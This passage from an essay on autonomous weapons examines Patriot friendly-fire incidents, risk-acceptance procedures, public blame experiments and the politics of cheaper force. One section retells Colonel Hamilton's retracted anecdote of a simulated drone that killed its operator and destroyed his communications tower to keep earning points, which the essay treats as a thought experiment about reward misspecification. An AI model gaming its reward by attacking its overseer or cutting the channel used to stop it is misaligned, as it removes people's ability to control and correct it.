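The first was a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and which crews were allowed to shoot at in self-defence. The IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder system should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but it failed. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. According to British findings quoted in The Register (2004), a system error was to blame, along with inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. The Register dates the loss to the night of 22 to 23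 March, while Scharre gives 24 March.

After that, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile. But the battery was in automatic mode, so switching it to "ready" allowed it to fire, and it did. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 fighter, and Scharre reports that investigators never learned why it homed in on that aircraft.

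The Patriot also had a base-rate problem. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts nine engagements of enemy missiles against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With 60 Patriot units deployed, their radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to happen. The two shootdowns were about one for every 20,000 flights, which is the rate that matters to a pilot planning his next flight. An officer deciding whether to trust the next alarm would care more that they were two of the system's eleven engagements, or 18 percent. A report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

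The panel still judged the missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The operators had learned to trust the software because a heavy missile attack would leave no time to question it, but that attack never came, and they were instead operating among many friendly aircraft.

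These accidents may not have been "normal" in Perrow's sense. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that his theory neglects how armed forces buy software. It traces accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner to design decisions that contractors made, sometimes decades earlier, with little advice from the soldiers who would use the system. The Defense Science Board's findings on the Tornado fit this view. The IFF system had performed badly in many exercises before the war, so its failure was foreseeable, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, since it took a phantom missile, a misunderstood switch and an unexplained turn by the interceptor.

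A plywood drone with a camera is much simpler than a Patriot battery, so Perrow's theory adds less to the case against it. When such a drone attacks a bread van, the most likely cause is that one component performed badly, which the calculation with p and N already covers. The theory becomes more relevant when many drones share data, receive commands from other software and fly among jammers and interceptors. But even a single drone without a link has one of Perrow's two features, because nobody can intervene between recognition and explosion.

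### Mistakes that no sensor can correct

Better equipment could prevent many of the errors described so far. A thermal camera may show that the shape under the trees is a tractor, not a tank, and more varied training pictures should make the software less dependent on scenery. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists what a good radar system should handle, including new kinds of target, unseen conditions, clutter and jamming. These problems are hard, but testers can recognise progress because they know what was in the picture.

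Other questions can't be answered from the picture. Whether a farmer is a civilian depends on what he is doing and for whom, and he may use the same tractor to tow a gun one day and a plough the next. A man with his hands up may be surrendering, stretching or signalling to someone behind him. A sharper camera would not solve the problem of Sparrow's unconscious soldier either.

Proportionality is harder still, because it requires someone to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Suppose a drone could count everyone near a truck without error, predict the blast to the metre, and calculate that an attack would kill two bystanders. Whether those deaths would be excessive depends on how much the truck matters to the battle, which in turn depends on the commander's plans and on what the enemy does next. Even with all this information, two careful lawyers might disagree about whether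 the attack was proportionate.

To measure the software's error rate, testers need a correct answer for each case. They can establish whether an object is a tank, but they have only people's opinions about whether an attack would be excessive. If they train software to match those opinions, its error rate measures how often it disagrees with the people they asked. A developer can therefore report a very low error rate without having tested the hardest part of the decision, which is whether the software is right about an attack being excessive.

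Operators have trouble with these questions too, and often have a worse view than the camera. But they can sometimes wait, ask another unit or call off the attack because something seems wrong. A rule that made a drone turn away in every doubtful case would be a real safeguard, though somebody would still have to define which cases are doubtful.

### The comparison with human error

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept every premise of the argument and still deny that it matters. Artillery shells stray, pilots bomb the wrong building, and human operators mistakenly targeted a white Toyota in Kabul. If every weapon carries a residual risk, that risk alone is no reason to reject autonomous ones. On this view, the choice should depend on which weapon wrongfully kills fewer people, and Arkin's case for machines rests on the hope that software will wrongfully kill fewer than humans do.

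This seems right, though incomplete. Rifles also fail sometimes, so anyone who rejected autonomous weapons for that reason alone would have to reject rifles too.

The difficulty, as with Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels, is the lack of published figures. A fair comparison would need at least:

- the number of attacks by each kind of weapon, including those that hit nothing;
- an investigation of who or what each attack hit, with the same standard of proof for both;
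- the number of civilians and civilian vehicles nearby, because of the base-rate effect;
- the weather, the jamming and the kind of target, so that drones don't get the easy missions and people the hard ones;
- the number of victims as well as the number of errors.

The last item can outweigh the others. NDTV mentions a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children and which the Pentagon has been investigating. In a tally of mistaken attacks, it would count as one, the same as a strike on a bread van.

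The samples would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 23,500 attacks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of two in a thousand from a rate of one in a thousand. Armies in Ukraine probably launch enough drones for that, but they don't investigate every attack, and the weapons that most need investigating send back no video.

Single cases can't fill the gap, because operators have caught a machine's error in some and missed it in others. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The operator who approved the attack on the Tornado could also have overruled a machine but didn't. Army investigators criticised the Patriot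 crews for "trusting the system without question".

Human operators' error rate can also fall. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, describes how the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009 to protect civilians. For instance, planners used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in a place before an attack. Civilian casualties fell, apparently without making the missions less effective. So even if a drone makes fewer errors than careless operators, it may not make fewer than careful ones, and an army that wants fewer wrongful deaths can improve its procedures without buying software. Software developers could reply that their product will improve too, probably faster.

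Even with good data, the average error rate would not be enough to judge these weapons. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that military AI may reduce human error and still introduce new kinds of mistakes. If two weapons have the same average, but one occasionally makes a hundred errors in a day, an army has good reason to prefer the other. Deaths can also rise while the error rate falls. If drones make half as many errors per attack and the army attacks three times as often, wrongful attacks rise by half.

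The objection therefore refutes a blanket rejection of autonomous weapons but doesn't justify using them. Anyone who wants to launch them among civilian traffic still has to show that their rate of wrongful killing is lower.

### Who signs for what remains

Safety engineers don't expect to remove every risk, so they have a procedure for what is left. The American military's standard is MIL-STD-882, which the Pentagon's directive applies to autonomous weapons. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate the severity and probability of the accident each could cause, and combine the two ratings into a level of risk. They first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they reduce the risk with safety devices, then warnings, and finally training and procedures.

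A named official then has to accept the remaining risk in writing before the system exposes anyone to it. The greater the risk, the more senior the official must be. A programme manager can accept a low risk, while a high one goes to the top acquisition official of the army, navy or air force. Acceptance doesn't make the weapon safer, but it puts on record that the official knew of the danger and decided it was worth taking.

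The procedure works well for a hazard such as a warhead that might explode in storage, because engineers can estimate the probability from tests and it varies little between depots. The probability that a drone will attack a bread van depends on the road, the season and the enemy, so an estimate from the test range may be wrong by the time the crew launches. Officers can also object on behalf of soldiers who sleep beside the warhead, but nobody in the process speaks for the villagers on the other side of the front.

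Officials could accept the remaining risk more honestly by writing it down as a number. If a drone has passed 3,000 representative trials without an error, the results are compatible with an error rate of up to about one in a thousand. An official who approves 10,000 attacks would then be accepting up to ten wrongful ones. After only 300 clean trials, the figure would be up to a hundred. Many officials would hesitate to sign a form with the higher figure, which would give developers a reason to run the other 2,700 trials. The number would hold only for the conditions tested, so the form would need an expiry date and a description of where it applied.

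Political pressure in Washington favors faster approval. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, which it must then review every year, according to CSIS. Annual review could help because the software changes quickly. In a letter, Gallego warned that the short deadline might lead to less testing and asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians.

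In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate memo on counter-drone weapons, which is one example of how approval can be made faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials are to grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The Pentagon later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

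Delay is a risk when enemy drones are approaching a barracks, and a weapon that only shoots down uncrewed aircraft endangers few bystanders. The memo doesn't cover drones that hunt vehicles. If the Pentagon extended the same principles to them, an official who doubted the tests would have to explain his refusal in writing to people who wanted the weapon immediately, and he would probably have no data on civilian vehicles to cite.

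## How the public judges a machine's fatal error

An official may accept a rate of up to ten wrongful attacks in 10,000, but the public hears about these attacks one at a time and wants to know how each could have happened. People accept some explanations much more readily than others, even when the number of deaths is the same.

### Errors that no attentive person would make

Suppose an autonomous drone searching for armoured vehicles dives into a village bus shelter, killing four people. Its classifier misclassified the shelter as an armoured vehicle, and nobody can reconstruct why. Anyone looking at the camera's picture would have seen a bus shelter. This is an inhuman-seeming error, a mistake that observers think no attentive person would have made.

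Such errors don't have to be frequent or grave. A drone that keeps mistaking bakery trucks for army trucks errs often, but most people can see how the two might look alike from the air. If the shelter had been empty, the error would have been trivial but still just as strange. The term describes how an error looks from outside, whatever its cause, so it can also apply to operators, who sometimes do inexplicable things. Software often makes the same mistakes a person would.

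When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in July 1988, far more people died, but the mistake is easier to understand because most people have at some time been frightened and seen what they expected to see. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport also used by military aircraft and flew towards the ship. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. US Navy investigators attributed the crew's error to stress and the expectation of an attack.

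People can understand how a mistake happened without forgiving it. Iran's government maintained that the attack was deliberate, so whether an error seems human depends partly on who is judging. The software also had the correct altitude, so the altitude error was human.

The attack on the bus shelter might still damage an army's reputation more than a human mistake that killed the same four people, partly because it looks senseless. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues developed a model in which blame for an accident depends on whether somebody had a duty to prevent it and was able to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, applies this model to AI. People can argue about whether the captain of the Vincennes was able to prevent his mistake, but a single glance would have prevented the attack on the bus shelter, so observers are likely to blame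 whoever arranged for nobody to look.

The error may also recur in every copy of the software. When people understand an error, they can learn what to avoid, such as driving a truck that looks like an army truck. But after the attack on the shelter, villagers don't know what else the drones might mistake for an armoured vehicle, so they can't protect themselves. This seems the strongest reason to expect a greater loss of trust, because the villagers' fear would be reasonable.

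Finally, no person made the error, so nobody can apologise for it as their own. A commander can apologise for launching the drone, but not for mistaking the target for a tank. This reason is weaker than the other two, because governments and companies often apologise for things that no particular person did, and the victims' families may care more about whether the apology comes with money and an explanation.

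However, people might judge a program less harshly than an operator for the same strike. If an operator flew a drone into an obvious bus shelter, many people would suspect that he meant to kill civilians. They might more readily believe that a program did it by accident, and most people judge an accident less harshly than a murder. Experiments could test whether people judge the program more or less harshly overall.

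### Who gets the blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how much control a machine had, from none to full autonomy. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

That is encouraging for operators, who might otherwise become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little control over. But participants in such an experiment learn how autonomous the machine was, while newspaper readers may learn only that somebody approved the strike. The result also doesn't show that people blamed anyone else more, because they don't have a fixed amount of blame to distribute.

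The public may place some of the blame on the machine. The University of Essex's *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2023) reports that Rael Dawtry, a psychologist at the university, and his colleagues presented scenarios to more than 400 people. In one, an armed humanoid robot's machine guns go off during a raid on a terrorist compound and kill a teenage girl. Participants blamed the robot more when the description made it sound more sophisticated, although the outcome was the same. In other studies, the team called various devices, including fairly simple factory machines, either "autonomous robots" or "machines". The label "autonomous robots" alone led people to hold the devices more responsible.

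Advertising a drone as intelligent may lead people to blame it for a fatal error, but that doesn't necessarily protect the company that sold it. People can blame a machine and still think its maker owes compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites an experiment in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected the developers to pay more.

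Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky* (2017), compared a human pilot with a machine. They recruited 720 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In their scenario, based on the film *Eye in the Sky*, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the strike could kill a child. Each participant read about a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that either launched the missile or cancelled the attack.

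| Decision | Thought the pilot was wrong | Thought the drone or AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the missile | 15% | 28% |
| Cancel the attack | 26% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Participants blamed the pilot 0.28 standard deviations more than the machines for cancelling, and 0.16 less for launching. By convention, researchers call a difference of about 0.2 small. Results were similar in a second study of 549 people.

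People held the pilot and the machine to the same rule. In the later studies, 80 to 83 percent thought the missile should be launched, whoever or whatever was deciding. Malle and colleagues suggest that participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders excused him for launching and counted against him for cancelling. They suggest that the machine seemed more independent, and that orders excused it less. In a third study with 556 people, the researchers used the word "autonomous" only once, and the difference between pilot and drone shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This fits Dawtry's finding that the label matters.

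The experiment is limited as evidence about fatal errors because the pilot and the machine both have information about the child, so participants were judging a hard choice, not a mistake. The researchers also excluded people who denied that a machine could be a moral agent. These people made up 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone, and most of them assigned the machine little or no blame. About half the public may therefore think that blaming a drone makes no sense, and the results leave out their views.

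Studies of self-driving cars are also inconclusive. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one by Awad and colleagues, who found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving, people blamed the system less if both had made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. In another experiment, people blamed a human, an organised group and a robot about equally.

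These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked participants about different parties. Zwald and colleagues asked about the operator, Dawtry's team about the robot, and Malle's team about whichever of them made the decision. A reasonable reading is that when people accept a machine as an agent, the more independent it seems, the more they judge the machine itself and the less they blame the operator. Whether the machine then gets more blame than a human would have depends on what it did.

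This research largely leaves out commanders, who often have the most to answer for. In *AI in the Sky*, commanders approve the strike, but participants judged only the pilot or the machine. An experiment that asked people to judge the commander, the programmers, the ministry, the operator and the drone separately for the same death would be more useful than another comparison of pilot and machine.

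### Whether fewer errors win people over

An army could try to answer public anger by showing that its drones make fewer mistakes than its operators. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026) tested how such information affects support in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and whether support depends on the enemy being a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, though support was higher in China. The kind of enemy made no significant difference, which addresses a concern that earlier experiments had inflated approval by using terrorists as targets.

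An earlier American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), shows how large the effect of such information can be. In June 2022, 999 adults read about an international force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The force's commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and participants chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for the attack. Some read nothing about the likelihood of error. Others read that past operations had shown the two drones to be equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that one was less likely to do so.

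| Information about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 times | 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 times (not significant) | 66% |

I estimated the last three percentages from the odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy appears to have been enough to raise support for the autonomous drone from a small minority to a majority, while a larger advantage added little. Participants seem to have cared more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was. About a third still chose the human pilot when he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake.

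Support partly recovers when people believe that the machine makes fewer errors. But the participants had no reason to doubt the figures, whereas a real army would have to persuade people that its figures were true. After a fatal error, many would suspect it of choosing figures to excuse itself.

In a separate survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. But Zwald and colleagues found that autonomy had little effect on how much people trusted a system's reliability. The results may differ because the questions did. Estimating two risks side by side makes people think about how they differ, which they may not do when judging a single system. Reliability can also mean that a drone flies and explodes as it should, rather than that it hits the right people.

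Fear of error doesn't fully explain the preference for remote-controlled drones, because people who thought the two risks were equal still tended to prefer them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examined two other explanations, responsibility and dignity. Telling some participants that the risk was equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths didn't make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths from an autonomous drone, and 55 percent said the same about moral responsibility. But these people were no less likely than the other respondents to choose the autonomous drone.

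The philosophers' central worry about responsibility therefore seems to have little influence on which weapon people prefer, though it may matter more after somebody has died. A promise to hold officers accountable is also easy to make, and participants may not have believed it. Restraints on an army before it attacks could affect people's views more. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), based on a survey from March 2021, argues that the public's view of a strike can depend on how a country uses its drones and on whether it limits strikes by itself or together with other countries.

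A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants questions to measure their concern about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously than existing methods. They found limited evidence that people with greater concern for dignity were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation can't show that the concern caused the opposition.

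Moral objections carry more weight in ordinary polls. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites an Ipsos survey in which 61 percent of respondents in several countries opposed autonomous weapons. Of the opponents in a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 percent said such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent said they would be unaccountable, and only 42 percent worried about technical failures. Yet information about errors changes people's views far more than these answers suggest. Perhaps people say the weapons cross a moral line because they expect them to kill the wrong people, and change their minds when they no longer expect that.

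The experiments may also lead respondents to that conclusion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2015 US experiment in which support was 61 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they were offensive and no more effective. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) objects that research of this kind, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, primed people to think about usefulness and left out moral concerns. On this view, Horowitz measured when people will set their morals aside rather than what they believe is moral.

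The dispute matters legally because the Martens Clause, in the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons go against the public conscience. That evidence is weaker if opinion shifts as soon as people see a favourable error rate. But the objection to Horowitz's method also applies to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, since people who have just read a list of error rates are likely to decide by error rates. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, take a middle position. They argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on moral conviction and on whether the person is concerned about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes.

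Japanese participants were much less hostile to autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people to imagine leading a country at war and choosing how to fight in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties: ten of their own combatants, 100 enemy combatants and 100 enemy civilians. Using autonomous weapons would cause 100 casualties, all on the enemy's side. People tended to choose the autonomous weapons and were no more willing to use remotely controlled ones. Civilian casualties strongly influenced them, and men were more willing than women to use the weapons.

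The scenarios probably explain much of the sharp contrast with the 7 percent in the American experiment. Arai and Matsumoto fixed the number of casualties in advance, so respondents had no reason to fear that the machine would make mistakes. They also used only 445 of 1,200 responses after checking that people had understood the questions, so the remaining respondents had presumably read more carefully than most people read the news.

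Arai and Matsumoto designed their survey partly in response to a Dutch study by Verdiesen and colleagues, in which soldiers and civilians read about a vehicle approaching a military convoy at high speed. Participants felt more anxious about an autonomous weapon than about a drone under human control and thought it showed less respect for human dignity, but they considered the two weapons' actions equally harmful and equally fair. Arai and Matsumoto object that civilians died in every version of the story, so the study couldn't show how people would react if the machine spared them. That limitation matters less for judging reactions to a fatal error. The study suggests that a death can make people more uneasy about an autonomous weapon than about a human-controlled drone without making them think its action was worse.

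*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI. Consistent with the earlier findings on autonomy, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was the belief that AI in general is beneficial. If that relationship is causal, repeated bad experiences with civilian AI could make people less tolerant of military AI, even if the weapons had not changed.

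### The experiment nobody has run

Participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* made all their choices before anybody had died. The article notes that seeing an algorithm make a mistake is one reason people turn against algorithms, and that people tolerate human errors better than machine errors. Somebody who accepts a safer drone because of its record may feel differently after watching it hit a bus shelter.

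None of these experiments tested errors that seem inhuman, either. They varied the weapon's error rate, independence or name, but not how senseless its mistake looked. The nearest evidence comes from *Too brutal for war*, an experiment in which Americans compared military strikes. The expected number of civilian casualties influenced them most, but the type of weapon still mattered when the casualties were the same. This makes it plausible that the same death toll can damage an army's reputation to different degrees. But the experiment does not appear to have included autonomous weapons.

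A direct test of the claim about inhuman-seeming errors would need four versions of the same story, each with four deaths. An operator or a program mistakenly attacks either a civilian truck that resembles an army truck or an obvious bus shelter. Participants then say how much they trust the army and whether it should keep using the weapon. The claim is right if changing the target from the truck to the shelter damages trust more when a program made the mistake. If the change damages trust more when an operator made the mistake, people probably suspect him of murder.

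The test would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the two changes. That is roughly three times as many as in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, but only a third as many as in the nine-country survey.

### A fatal error that never happened

Autonomous weapons can also attract bad publicity without making any error. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because he kept it from earning points. When its trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, Hamilton said, it destroyed the communications tower he used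 to stop it.

The society published a summary of the talk, and news outlets around the world reported that a military AI had turned on its operator. The air force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The story is a useful thought experiment about rewarding a machine for the wrong thing, but it is not evidence of how any real weapon behaves. It has little relevance to the drones in Ukraine, whose image classifiers have no representation of an operator. It also describes a different fault from the attack on the bus shelter, because the imagined drone identifies the operator correctly and kills him for obstructing it.

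The story probably did some harm to the reputation of military AI. Dawtry's results suggest that people blame a machine more when a description makes it seem more like an agent, and this story did so strongly by giving the drone a goal, an enemy and a second plan when the first one failed. But nobody seems to have surveyed people before and after the reports, so it is unknown how much harm the story did or how much of it the correction undid.

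### From survey answers to political costs

A survey can show that people oppose autonomous weapons, but not that they will act on that view. A fatal error has a political consequence only if the error itself, rather than something else that happened at the time, leads to a lost election, a minister's resignation, a cancelled programme or an ally's refusal to cooperate.

People who disapprove of a wrongful killing don't always punish the government responsible. Four months after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Americans elected as president George H. W. Bush, who as vice-president had defended the ship's conduct at the United Nations. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the United States apologized but punished no one. These cases show that a government can survive a grave mistake when the victims are foreigners, but both were human errors, so they can't show how much political damage a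 machine's error would have done.

Scholars disagree about why. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, one camp believes Americans have learned to judge wars by the law of armed conflict, so reports of unlawful killing would reduce their support. Another believes they mainly care about winning and bringing their own soldiers home, and hardly notice foreign civilian deaths unless these get in the way of success. Even if the second camp is right, an error that seems unlike one a human would make might matter to the public, because an army that mistakes a bus shelter for an armoured vehicle also looks unlikely to win.

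A civilian accident better illustrates the consequences a senseless error can have. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. An attentive driver would have realised that somebody might be under the car.

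Within two months of a Cruise taxi dragging a person, California had suspended the company's permits, Cruise had recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive had resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later. The recall was necessary because every car could have made the same mistake, whereas regulators don't take all human drivers off the road when one of them drags somebody. The case is imperfect evidence, though, because the authorities also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, which may have harmed the company more than the accident did. The comparison with military drones is also limited because an army at war has no regulator that can take away its permits.

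The August 2026 reports on Zaporizhzhia attracted attention and offered a chance to observe political consequences in war. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from Czech public television, quotes Serhii Minaiev, an air-defence commander in Zaporizhzhia, as warning that in a few years people would be living in the film *The Terminator*. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* begins with the familiar warning that AI can make mistakes and raises the question of who takes responsibility when it does.

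The three victims at Zaporizhzhia apparently died because of a steering failure, which most people would find easy to understand. Commentators were alarmed instead that software had chosen the target at all. The press reaction is therefore evidence about how people regard autonomous targeting, but very little evidence about how they regard a machine's senseless mistake.

The reports have drawn attention, but so far they do not seem to have caused any clear political damage. ČT24 mentions a recent joint statement in which Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now called on governments and technology companies to stop the spread of military AI, but nothing shows that the statement was a response to the strike.

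Russia is also a poor case for measuring such reputational damage. Governments that already condemn it for its attacks on civilians in Kherson and on petrol stations have little reason to think much worse of it because software selected the propane tank. Inside Russia, people who depend on state media may never have heard of the three victims. A democracy whose drone destroyed a bus shelter in an allied country would risk much more damage to its reputation.

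Even a modest change in opinion would be hard to attribute to the strike without a survey from before it. Jungherr and colleagues collected their answers six months earlier, so repeating their questions now could show whether support for autonomous weapons has fallen. A fall would not prove that Zaporizhzhia was the cause, because other AI news in the meantime could also have changed opinion. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, where people have the most experience of these drones, or Russia, whose government launched them.

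## How the change affects the politics of using force

Senator Ruben Gallego said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that once AI takes people out of the decision to kill, killing becomes easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". Even if autonomous drones made no errors and never hit a civilian, this criticism would still apply if they led a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

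### Whether autonomy makes force cheaper

Suppose a government wants to destroy a militia's camps across the border. If it sends infantry, some of them will die, and their families and the opposition will ask what they died for. If it sends piloted drones, it risks none of its own people there, but it needs hundreds of trained people, many of whom will see what they did and may talk about it. If it sends autonomous drones, it needs only the drones and a few launch crews, who don't see the strikes. The government then has less to explain at home, so it may use force more often and for worse reasons.

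The legal scholar Paul Kahn wrote about "riskless warfare" in 2002, after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. He argued that soldiers are allowed to kill each other because each side endangers the other. In his view, an army that faces no danger is acting more like a police force, which may use force only against the guilty, and most enemy conscripts are not guilty. Kahn also warned that if a government keeps its soldiers out of the enemy's reach, the enemy may attack the country's civilians instead.

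The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps described piloted drones as a moral hazard, a situation in which people take more risks because somebody else would suffer the consequences. Voters whose relatives aren't fighting have little reason to ask what a war is for.

Libya offers some support for this. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration told Congress that the limit didn't apply to the air campaign in Libya, partly because American forces faced so little risk of casualties, and this argument helped it avoid a vote.

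But the Americans in that campaign flew crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones. NATO had already flown over Kosovo for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. When a powerful state attacks a weak one from the air, its own side already faces hardly any risk, so autonomy can do little to reduce it.

Low risk can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have faced much more pressure to go ahead.

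Autonomy mainly adds scale. Each piloted drone needs three to six people, so keeping a hundred in the air at once takes 300 to 600, and the number of trained crews limits how many attacks an army can make. If four people can launch 20 autonomous drones an hour, the limit becomes how many drones the factories can build. One Ukrainian model costs $448, so 10,000 would cost about $4.5 million. A government could then keep up a campaign of small attacks for years without needing a decision big enough for parliament to notice.

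Fewer people would also know what happened in an autonomous drone campaign. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about the American drone campaign and was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021. An autonomous campaign would involve fewer people like Hale, and they might have less information to leak.

### Deniability

An autonomous drone that transmits nothing and runs free software on a computer anyone can buy leaves less evidence of who sent it than a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone. In 1960 the United States claimed that an aircraft shot down over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather. It had to drop the story when the Soviet government produced the pilot, who was alive and had been spying. A remotely piloted drone has no pilot on board to capture, but its radio link can still lead investigators to the people flying it.

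The difficulty of identifying who launched a drone matters little near a front line. Nobody seriously wondered whose drones had flown into Zaporizhzhia. It matters more if a drone blows up a fuel depot in a country at peace and several governments or armed groups might have launched it.

A government can also admit that the drone was its own but deny that it meant to hit the target. A commander could blame the software for a deliberate attack on a bus, and his government could do the same after an attack on an embassy. The excuse may work badly, though, because everyone knows it could be used to cover up a deliberate attack. If the software really did mistake the embassy for a barracks, the victims' government might not believe the explanation and could retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered.

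### Wars of choice and wars of defence

The argument that autonomous drones make it easier for governments to use force hardly applies to Ukraine, which is fighting a war it did not choose. Drones that replace scarce soldiers help it defend itself, and if other small countries can do the same cheaply, stronger neighbours may be less willing to attack them. At most, autonomous drones could make it easier for Ukraine to keep fighting when it might otherwise have accepted a settlement, but that isn't obviously bad for a country under invasion.

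The argument doesn't fit Russia well either, because casualties have done little to restrain its government. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, yet the invasion has continued. The argument applies best to democracies that are sensitive to their own losses and can choose whether to fight. There, piloted drones and aircraft have already had most of the effect Kahn feared, and autonomy would extend that effect to longer and larger campaigns.

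### Official assurances that a human decides

Fully autonomous killing is unpopular in most countries where researchers have asked about it, so most governments have good reason to avoid appearing to do it. They can limit what their weapons do or describe the weapons carefully.

In a 2026 Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV, an official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The official was talking about the present, so the two statements are compatible. But the official didn't say which decisions are critical. If the launch is the critical decision, an army could send out drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia without breaking such a promise.

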